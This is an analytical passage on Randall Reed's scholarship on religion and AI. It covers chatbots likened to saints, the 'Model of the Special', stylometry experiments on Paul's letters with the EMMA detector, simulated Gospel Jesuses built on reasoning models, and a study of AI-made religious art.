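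The tweets support the theory only in part. It works well for the Lyft driver, whose jobs come from a system that the company does not explain, but less well for someone happy with a Spotify playlist, since very little depends on that. Singler (2023) opened *AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods*, a reply to her critics, with a comment she had recently received: if a friend said that your jeans were "really blessing you", nobody would conclude that the friend thought jeans were a god. Jeans are neither opaque nor powerful, so people evidently use this language even when neither condition holds. Singler had herself warned in 2020 against explaining religion by need alone, because that leaves out desire, culture, aesthetics and the way things spread online.

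Reed ended his essay by warning that people who explain the world by appealing to a god give up responsibility for it and ask for favors when they could be experimenting and looking for explanations. He wrote that the Enlightenment, for all its problems, was a moment when human beings took responsibility for understanding their world, and that they now had to do so again with AI. He considered religious language an understandable first response, but wrote that it "must not be our final riposte".

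The drivers may not have needed the warning. Singler mentions online discussions of how location and ratings affect the jobs drivers get and how to game the system, which is the kind of experimenting Reed recommends. The first tweet in her collection also shows that its author knew who was responsible. It said that the algorithm would bless the Facebook updates of the chewing gum brand Trident because Trident had money. Drivers can understand a dispatch system and still have no power to change it, yet Reed's essay has surprisingly little about the companies that own the algorithms, considering that he had written a book about Marx.

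### Chatbots as saints

ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave people an AI that could answer their questions. O'Hara and Vaughan (2026) call the perception of such systems as divine "GPTheology" and write that people treat ChatGPT and other models as potential oracles. People go to oracles for advice, so this role is much friendlier than the one Reed described in 2018. Reed himself proposed in a 2025 essay for the Social Science Research Council that chatbots resemble saints.

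He arrived at this through a broad definition of religion. In his interview with the American Academy of Religion, Reed said that human beings have had "discourse with non-material beings for eons", and that we often call this religion. A chatbot runs on servers, but its users cannot see or touch it, so he expects religious studies to have something to offer. The definition may be too broad, since it would also cover a child's imaginary friend. But a sociologist can use it to compare people's relationships with such beings without deciding whether the beings exist.

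The essay draws on three people:

- **Mustafa Suleyman**, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called AI a "new digital species" in a 2024 talk. He predicted that AIs would become companions with near-perfect IQ and great empathy, and that everyone might have a tutor, doctor, lawyer and coach in their pocket.
- **Peter Brown**, a historian of early Christianity, described saints as "invisible friends" who cared for a person from birth until after death. He connected them with patronage in the Roman Empire, where nobles protected and helped people below them.
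- **Robert Orsi**, who studied modern Catholics, wrote about women's devotion to St. Jude, which became popular in the 1930s. One woman credited Jude with help throughout her life, from finding her a prom date to finding the neighborhood where she retired.

Reed combines them to argue that saints and chatbots have similar origins and uses. Saints were once human, and believers think their holiness has made them something more. Chatbots come from human writing, and the amount they have taken in has made them more than any single human. Both are always available and help people deal with a dangerous and confusing world. He cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship first among the uses of generative AI, followed by organizing one's life and finding a purpose.

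The comparison is most useful for describing what users do. The devotees Orsi studied brought ordinary troubles to a sympathetic listener, and the relationship became more personal over the years. Many people now use chatbots this way. The comparison also explains why a user may prefer a companion to a god. Reed writes that Jude does not "tower over his devotees" as a distant God might.

The comparison with saints works less well as an account of what chatbots are. Reed concedes that chatbots may lack the "sheen of holiness" that saints have, which is a large concession because in his own account holiness made the saints more than human. He also says that Jude's human struggles make him approachable, but a chatbot was only trained on text about struggles and has had none itself. Saints were also never entirely non-material. Much of Brown's book is about their graves and relics, where people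 gathered, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is usually private.

Unlike a saint, a chatbot also writes back. Someone who prays to St. Jude has to find the answer in later events and can always find one, since a disappointment may turn out to have been for the best. A chatbot replies in seconds, and the reply can be plainly wrong. Reed mentions that leading chatbots miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" in 2024, which he treats as evidence of how they have since learned. Reed also says saints are timeless, whereas the company that runs a chatbot can change its personality or withdraw it without giving any say to a user who has confided in it for years.

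The idea of patronage could also apply to AI companies, though Reed does not take it this far. Roman patrons expected loyalty and service in return for their help, and AI companies expect subscriptions and often collect data. In the Social Science Research Council's *Navigating Human Agency, Uniqueness, and the Integration of Spiritual Practices*, which summarizes the forum where Reed's essay appeared, Heidi Campbell, a scholar of digital religion, liked the comparison with saints and thought it might help explain to religious communities why they should engage with AI. But she worried that people could become dependent on chatbots as spiritual companions, and that technology companies could exploit what users reveal.

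Reed might also have been more skeptical of Suleyman, who was describing products his own company sells. Reed's claim that *Her* "changed everything" for AI developers rests largely on statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman posted the word "her" when the company introduced a new voice mode in 2024 and said the film had "more than a little bit inspired us". These statements are good evidence that the film influenced the voice mode, but weaker evidence that it influenced the rest of the industry.

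By October 2026 Suleyman was arguing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. Reed's comparison can still hold if he is right, because scholars can study devotion to St. Jude without settling whether Jude hears the prayers.

### The book with Tracy Trothen

In *Understanding Religion and Artificial Intelligence: Meaning-Making in the Digital Age*, Reed and Trothen (2026) ask whether AI is just another tool or something "Special". The publisher, Routledge, and the library catalog at Tübingen both use this title, but the book appears as *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* in the AAR's interview and as *Understanding Artificial Intelligence and Religion* in Reed's profile at the Social Science Research Council. Sources also differ on the year because the book went on sale on September 15, 2025, with a copyright date of 2026.

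The nine chapters fall into four parts. The first covers relationships with AI in practical use, including companion chatbots such as Replika, assistive technology for aging adults, and agents such as self-driving cars and military drones. The second is about adding AI to art and sport, which many people already regard as special. Reed and Trothen then turn to teaching and the use of AI to simulate human beings, and finish with consciousness and the metaphors people use for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They also discuss "deadbots", which imitate people who have died.

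Reed and Trothen's "Model of the Special" describes how individuals, groups and cultures give AI its meaning, along a range from the mundane to the Sacred and the Demonic. In religious studies, Ann Taves had proposed in 2009 that scholars study how people set some things apart as "special" and treat religious things as one case of this. The approach lets Reed and Trothen include in one study a grieving user of a deadbot, a sports fan who resents an automated referee and an engineer who fears superintelligence, whether or not any of them is religious.

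The model also brings Reed closer to Singler. In 2018 he thought that AI might in fact become god-like, whereas in the model AI is special because people make it so, and different groups can disagree about the same machine. The drawback is that almost anything can be special to someone, including a wedding ring or a favorite mug. The model is therefore most useful for explaining why one group finds a system sacred and another finds it demonic or dull.

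The assessments that accompany the book are endorsements, some from people close to the subject. Calvin Mercer, who had supported the proposal for an AAR group on AI in 2018, called the category of the special creative and "ethically useful". Geraci, whose side Singler had taken against Reed, praised the book's "keen insight into human-AI relationships". The theologian Ted Peters described the special as "a secular Sacred", probably the shortest explanation of the term, though the Demonic end of the range can still include the wrathful machine of Reed's 2018 article.

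## Experiments with software and digital methods

Alongside the essays, Reed has tried out AI software on religious texts and images, usually with a group of undergraduates. He made the case for this kind of work in a 2021 article in the journal *Religions*. Appalachian State University lists the article as "A.I. in Religion, A.I. for Religion, A.I. and Religion". Hardly anyone in religious studies used AI for research at the time. One exception was Wesley Wildman, who worked with colleagues on computer simulations to examine trends and theories in the field.

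### Classification

Reed bases his argument on the work of Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religions at the University of Chicago. Smith held that scholars of religion work by comparing things, and that they have to classify things to compare them. Narrow AI is good at classifying, so Reed concludes that it can do some of the field's central work.

Smith also thought that scholars make their categories instead of finding them. Biologists can aim for a natural classification because species are related by descent, but nothing in human culture works like genes. Whether a new movement counts as a church, a sect or a cult depends on which traits the scholar chooses to consider. In what Smith called "polythetic" classification, members of a category share enough of a set of traits, but no single trait has to be common to all of them. Reed points out that AI nearly always classifies this way.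 A program trained on thousands of cat pictures has no definition of a cat, but can still recognize one without a tail.

To build such a program, a researcher splits a set of examples in two. The program adjusts its settings until it does well on the first part, and the researcher then tests it on the second. If people labeled the examples, the program learns their prejudices along with their knowledge. Smith had shown that scholars used to sort religions into Christianity and everything else, a polite way of separating true religion from false. A program trained on those labels would apply the same distinction to new texts. Reed therefore leaves the categories to scholars and has the machine apply them to material that nobody has reviewed.

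The conclusion is more modest than it first sounds, because Smith cared most about revising bad categories, and a program that applies fixed labels does not do that. It could still save a great deal of time. Reed, who suspects that the field's preference for written texts is partly a Protestant bias, imagines a scholar filming Catholics as they come forward for communion, some prayerful, some joyful and some bored. A few ordinary services would produce more footage than one person could study closely. The scholar would still have to decide what boredom looks like, and someone with a blank face may be deep in prayer.

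### EMMA and the letters of Paul

Scholars generally accept that Paul wrote seven of the thirteen New Testament letters that bear his name: Romans, 1 and 2 Corinthians, Galatians, Philippians, 1 Thessalonians and Philemon. Many think other people wrote the rest, known as the disputed Pauline letters, which include 1 Timothy and Titus. Reed wondered whether a program with no theological stake in the question would reach the same conclusion.

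Reed and his students used EMMA, a plagiarism detector with a simple website. The user uploads a text by a known author and then a second text, and EMMA returns a yes or no on whether the same author wrote both, often with a percentage for its certainty. Its developers advertised 85% accuracy and more than 50 mathematical measures of style, but kept the model private.

Reed gave EMMA the New International Version of Romans as a sample of Paul's writing, and it attributed 1 Timothy to Paul with 100% confidence. He then tested it on five samples, some his own and some by other people, and it classified three correctly. Five samples are too few to show much. A program that guessed at random would get at least three right half the time, and one that really was 85% accurate would get three or fewer right about one time in six.

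The students then varied what they gave EMMA.

| What the students changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Deleted the opening verses, which name Paul as the writer | EMMA was still 100% sure about 1 Timothy |
| Tried five more English translations | Similar verdicts across versions: yes to Romans, Galatians and the Corinthian letters, no to Philippians and Philemon, and about 40% or less, or a no, for 1 Thessalonians |
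| Supplied 1 Corinthians first instead of Romans | Titus fell from 69% to 35% |
| Made the texts the same length by cutting or combining them | Philemon became probably authentic |
| Kept a long sample of Paul but cut the test letters to 200 words | EMMA rejected all of Paul's letters except Galatians, at 54% |

EMMA's results supported the authenticity of one letter that most scholars reject and cast doubt on three that they accept. EMMA consistently rejected Genesis and Revelation, so it was not simply detecting biblical English, although it sometimes gave Matthew slightly more than 50%.

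The result for Titus is probably the most useful warning to other scholars. Someone who had tried only Romans would have reported that Paul probably wrote Titus, but trying only 1 Corinthians would have led to the opposite conclusion. The students guessed that Titus is closer in style to Romans. If they were right, EMMA's percentage measured how similar two texts were, not the probability that Paul wrote one of them.

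They also thought style explained why EMMA rejected Philemon, the only undisputed letter to an individual. But EMMA accepted 1 Timothy, which is also addressed to an individual. Length seems a better explanation, since Philemon is by far the shortest of the letters and the result changed when the students equalized the lengths. This is still uncertain, because if they lengthened Philemon by joining it to another letter, EMMA was no longer testing Philemon alone.

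Reed concluded that EMMA may have given too much weight to length and to formal or informal style, using them as stand-ins for authorship. A simpler reason length would matter is that a short text contains little evidence of anyone's style. Maciej Eder, who studies the statistics of literary style, has put the useful minimum for ancient Greek at about 3,000 consecutive words. All the disputed letters are shorter than that, as are four of the undisputed ones. A good detector given 200 words should report an inconclusive result, but EMMA returned a no.

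Using English translations is a more basic problem. Reed suspected that translators, knowing the tradition that Paul wrote 1 Timothy, might have made it and Romans sound more alike. Trying more translations was a sensible check, but all of them could share the fault. One argument against Paul's authorship is that 1 Timothy and Titus contain many words found nowhere else in his letters, and a translator may turn a rare Greek word into a common English one. The students would have needed the Greek texts to test this.

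Reed calls the experiment a "toy example" and reports none of the standard measures of accuracy. He wanted to learn how an AI handles a familiar problem, so he didn't mind that EMMA failed at it. But without those measures, his conclusions about EMMA are weaker. He could have uploaded passages of different lengths by modern authors, where the authorship is known, and seen how often EMMA made mistakes. That would have separated the effect of length from the effect of style much better than Paul's letters could.

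### The Temple in 2 Thessalonians

Biblical scholars judge a letter's authorship by its style, but also by how the churches in it are organized and whether it mentions anything that happened after Paul's death. Reed's example of such a mention is a reference in 2 Thessalonians to the Romans' destruction of the Jerusalem Temple in the year 70.

The example appears to be a mistake. The letter mentions the temple in 2:4, where a lawless figure takes his seat in it and declares himself to be God. Read literally, the verse suggests that the Temple was still standing or would be rebuilt. Some interpreters think the temple here means the church, in which case the verse doesn't help date the letter. Scholars who doubt that Paul wrote 2 Thessalonians usually rely on other evidence, such as how closely the letter follows the wording of 1 Thessalonians while giving a different account of when the end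 will come.

Reed used the example to propose a way around EMMA's limits, a pipeline of two programs. The first would sort texts by whether they were written before or after 70, and the second would compare their style with Paul's. The idea does not depend on 2:4, but the first step would be very hard. Researchers usually date texts by computer only to the nearest decade or century. In a competition to date the writings of a single Italian author, both entries struggled with narrow time windows and did much worse when the genre changed. A scholar of Paul would have far less text to work with, in several genres and by many authors.

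### Latour and the black box

Reed used actor–network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, to explain what had happened with EMMA. The theory treats tools and other non-human things as participants in action. Latour distinguished between intermediaries, which pass on what they receive more or less unchanged, and mediators, which alter it. Reed's keyboard is an intermediary because it puts the letters he types on the screen, while his word processor is a mediator because it corrects his spelling and sometimes replaces a word without his approval.

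A tool can change its user as well as the task. Reed gives the example of an attacker, who needs room to swing a baseball bat and has to get close to use a knife, but has neither limit with a gun. The gun affects what its owner can do, and perhaps what the owner decides to do.

EMMA is harmless by comparison, but it also changed the students' task. They began by asking who wrote 1 Timothy. EMMA accepted only texts of at least 200 words and could not use evidence about church organization or dates, so in practice they were asking how similar two English texts were. They also became a different kind of researcher, deleting verses and counting words to find out what the software was doing.

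Reed suggests that classification may itself be a mediator. Smith blamed bad classifications of religion on dividing everything into two, and on the theology and colonial politics behind it. Reed wonders whether the method also contributed, but decides not to second-guess Smith.

EMMA was a black box both because algorithms are usually opaque and because its owners kept its workings secret. Reed cites the writers Cathy O'Neil and Safiya Noble, who argue that such secrecy protects powerful institutions from having to justify their decisions. He pays more attention to companies here than in his essay on algorithm gods. He wants scholars to examine the whole network around a program, including the corporation and the programmers, and suggests that a better network might be founded on openness instead of profit.

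He mentions toolkits that Microsoft, IBM and Facebook released in 2019 to help explain the decisions of AI models. Facebook's is for researchers with access to a model's internals, so it would not have helped his students with EMMA. A proposal in *Experiments in Artificial Intelligence*, a session at the American Academy of Religion's November 2026 meeting, comes closer to what he wanted. The project would use AI coding tools to build an open research system for Greek religious texts from freely licensed collections, and people would make the final judgments. The system would avoid both the secrecy and the English translations.

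Actor–network theory is more useful as a reminder to look at the translators and the company as well as the program. It is less helpful for finding which part of a network caused an error. The students learned that length mattered by changing the length, which they could have done without reading Latour.

### Reasoning and newer classifiers

In 2021 Reed wrote that even the most advanced AI models could not reason or deal with facts or logical inferences. This is no longer true. In his 2025 essay for the Social Science Research Council, he wrote of chatbots' progress in counting the letters in "strawberry" that "their reasoning abilities have increased." Counting letters is a weak test, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are much better evidence of that increase. A current model can weigh style, church organization and date in a single argument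 about 2 Thessalonians, without a pipeline.

EMMA had no theological position, but a chatbot would not be the neutral judge that Reed hoped for, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing about Paul. If it answers that Paul did not write 1 Timothy, it may only be repeating the scholars whose conclusion it is supposed to check.

Specialized text classifiers have also improved. Older methods often depended on an expert to choose which features of a text to count. Newer ones, such as Google's language model BERT, learn features of grammar and meaning from large amounts of text. Researchers can then train them further to recognize particular authors. Ivan Yamshchikov and colleagues did this for ancient Greek in a study of works attributed to Plutarch, and their model identified authors with 80% accuracy. But in one set of comparisons, older methods that count short sequences of words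 or letters did better on some tasks, while a version of BERT did best where there was a lot of text by each author.

As of 2025, scholars do not seem to have applied models of this kind to the authorship of New Testament texts. Most computer studies of Paul still measured the statistical distance between texts. Reed predicted in 2021 that religious studies would eventually use AI, but for Paul's letters this has taken longer than one might have expected.

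### GPT-2 and the classroom

In the *Religions* article, Reed mentioned AI that generates text or images only for completeness, and wrote that it had not yet shown any application to religious studies. A few months later he published *The theology of GPT‐2* (Reed, 2021), an article about a text generator. In it, he surveyed the development of AI and its problems of ethics and bias, argued that religious studies would help people make sense of a future AGI, and then examined how GPT-2 "might apprehend religion".

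GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learned to do this from millions of web pages, mostly in English, so its statements about religion are evidence of how people write about religion online rather than evidence of beliefs. The model is therefore an odd but possibly useful source for sociologists, who would otherwise have to sample those pages.

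Reed has also brought data and software into teaching. He and Alaina Doyle published "Teaching Religion with Data" in 2021 in a journal from the Wabash Center, which supports teachers of religion and theology. According to Appalachian State University's *Winter 2025-26 Newsletter* (2025), Reed and the philosopher Chris Bartel have taught a course called "AI, VR, and Ethics", and at least one student presented research from it at conferences.

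On a forum for users of Rasa, a program for building chatbots, Reed posted under the name Randywreed and described himself as "a hacker from my college days" who was trying to create a classroom assistant. The profile is undated, and it is not known whether he finished the chatbot or used it with students. Rasa has traditionally worked by classifying users' messages. A teacher building a classroom assistant this way has to list in advance the kinds of request students are likely to make, such as asking for a deadline, and supply examples of each. The program then assigns each new message to one of those kinds.

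### Digital Jesus and the thoughts of AI

The American Academy of Religion's *Member Spotlight Randall Reed* lists "Digital Jesus" as part of his current work. An article called *Digital Jesus* is probably an early result of the project, though the attribution is uncertain. It describes training GPT-3 on sayings of Jesus from several English translations and comparing its answers to a series of questions with the original model's. The retrained model wrote in a more authoritative and aphoristic style.

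The original GPT-3 was a good basis for comparison because it could already write about Jesus. The result is not very surprising, though, since a model trained on short, confident sayings will tend to produce more of them. It shows a change in style, which readers could easily mistake for a change in theological or ethical content. The article treats the AI as another interpreter of Jesus, much like a mediator in Latour's sense.

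By 2025 the project's design had changed, and according to the Social Science Research Council, Reed planned to compare the separate simulations for differences in doctrine and ethics. With separate simulations, a researcher could ask the Jesus of Mark and the Jesus of John the same question, whereas a model trained on all the sayings together blends its sources.

*The Thoughts of AI* (2025), Reed's paper for that year's AAR meeting, adds reasoning models to this plan. It proposes versions of Jesus based on Matthew, Mark, Luke, John and the Gospel of Thomas, a collection of sayings outside the New Testament. Reed wanted to see how their reasoning differed and whether it would change when they talked to one another. The abstract gives no results. Earlier that month, he also spoke on "Thinking about Thinking" at the North Carolina Religious Studies Association's annual meeting (*Annual Meeting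 November 1, 2025 Program*, 2025).

R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, prompted the paper. The model shows its "reasoning trace", the text it writes before answering, and Reed contrasts this transparency with the black box of earlier language models. R1 is easier to study than EMMA, and DeepSeek has released it for anyone to run. But a trace is more text from the same kind of system, and a model can give plausible reasons that had little to do with its answer. If the simulated Jesus of Mark cites a parable to explain a judgment, Reed could remove the parable from the source text and ask again to see whether the judgment changes. His students used this method on EMMA, and they would still need it with R1.

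Another problem is that the training data of any large language model already includes all four biblical Gospels. A model playing the Jesus of Mark may use material from John without attribution, and a conversation among the five could make them more alike because they share a model.

Publishers Weekly picked out "AI Experiments", the session that included the paper, as one that addressed questions of responsibility and freedom. Another speaker at the session had used R1 to translate a Chinese Buddhist text several times with different reference works. According to the American Academy of Religion, the choice of references fundamentally shaped the translations. The character of a simulated Jesus may likewise depend on which translation or commentary the researcher supplies.

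### Religious art made by AI

Appalachian State University's *CAS Senior Spotlight* reports that Mad Pilione, a member of Reed's research group, designed surveys and ran focus groups on how people engage with religious art. In 2025, Lucas White, also from Appalachian State, spoke about AI and religious art in the same North Carolina session as Reed.

*Synthetic Sacredness*, a paper on the program for the AAR's November 2026 meeting, probably comes from this project. The connection to Reed is inferred from the paper's subject and use of focus groups, which match the project's. The researchers showed participants biblical scenes by human artists and by AI. The study was single-blind, which normally means that participants were not told which was which, and had a crossover design, in which the same people see both kinds. The researchers analyzed transcripts of the discussions for emotion and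 themes.

The AI images often produced a stronger initial emotional reaction, but viewers then tended to have trouble connecting the symbols into a story. The human works were less accessible at first, but people found more in them as they kept looking.

Hiding the source was important because people consistently judge AI products worse than human art even when the quality is comparable, as Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025) note in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*. They recorded viewers' eye movements in front of religious art to see whether this bias also affects how people look at the art. In *Synthetic Sacredness*, the AI images did well at first when viewers had no label to react to, so their weaker results later are harder to dismiss as prejudice.

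The paper goes further and argues that AI lacks the capacity for sustained narrative and symbolic intention. Focus groups cannot establish that, because they show only how some viewers responded to some pictures, and the responses depend heavily on how the researchers chose the pictures. A painting people still look at after several centuries has survived a long process of selection, while the AI image may have taken a minute to make. A fairer test might use new paintings by living artists, or AI images that an artist had spent weeks revising.
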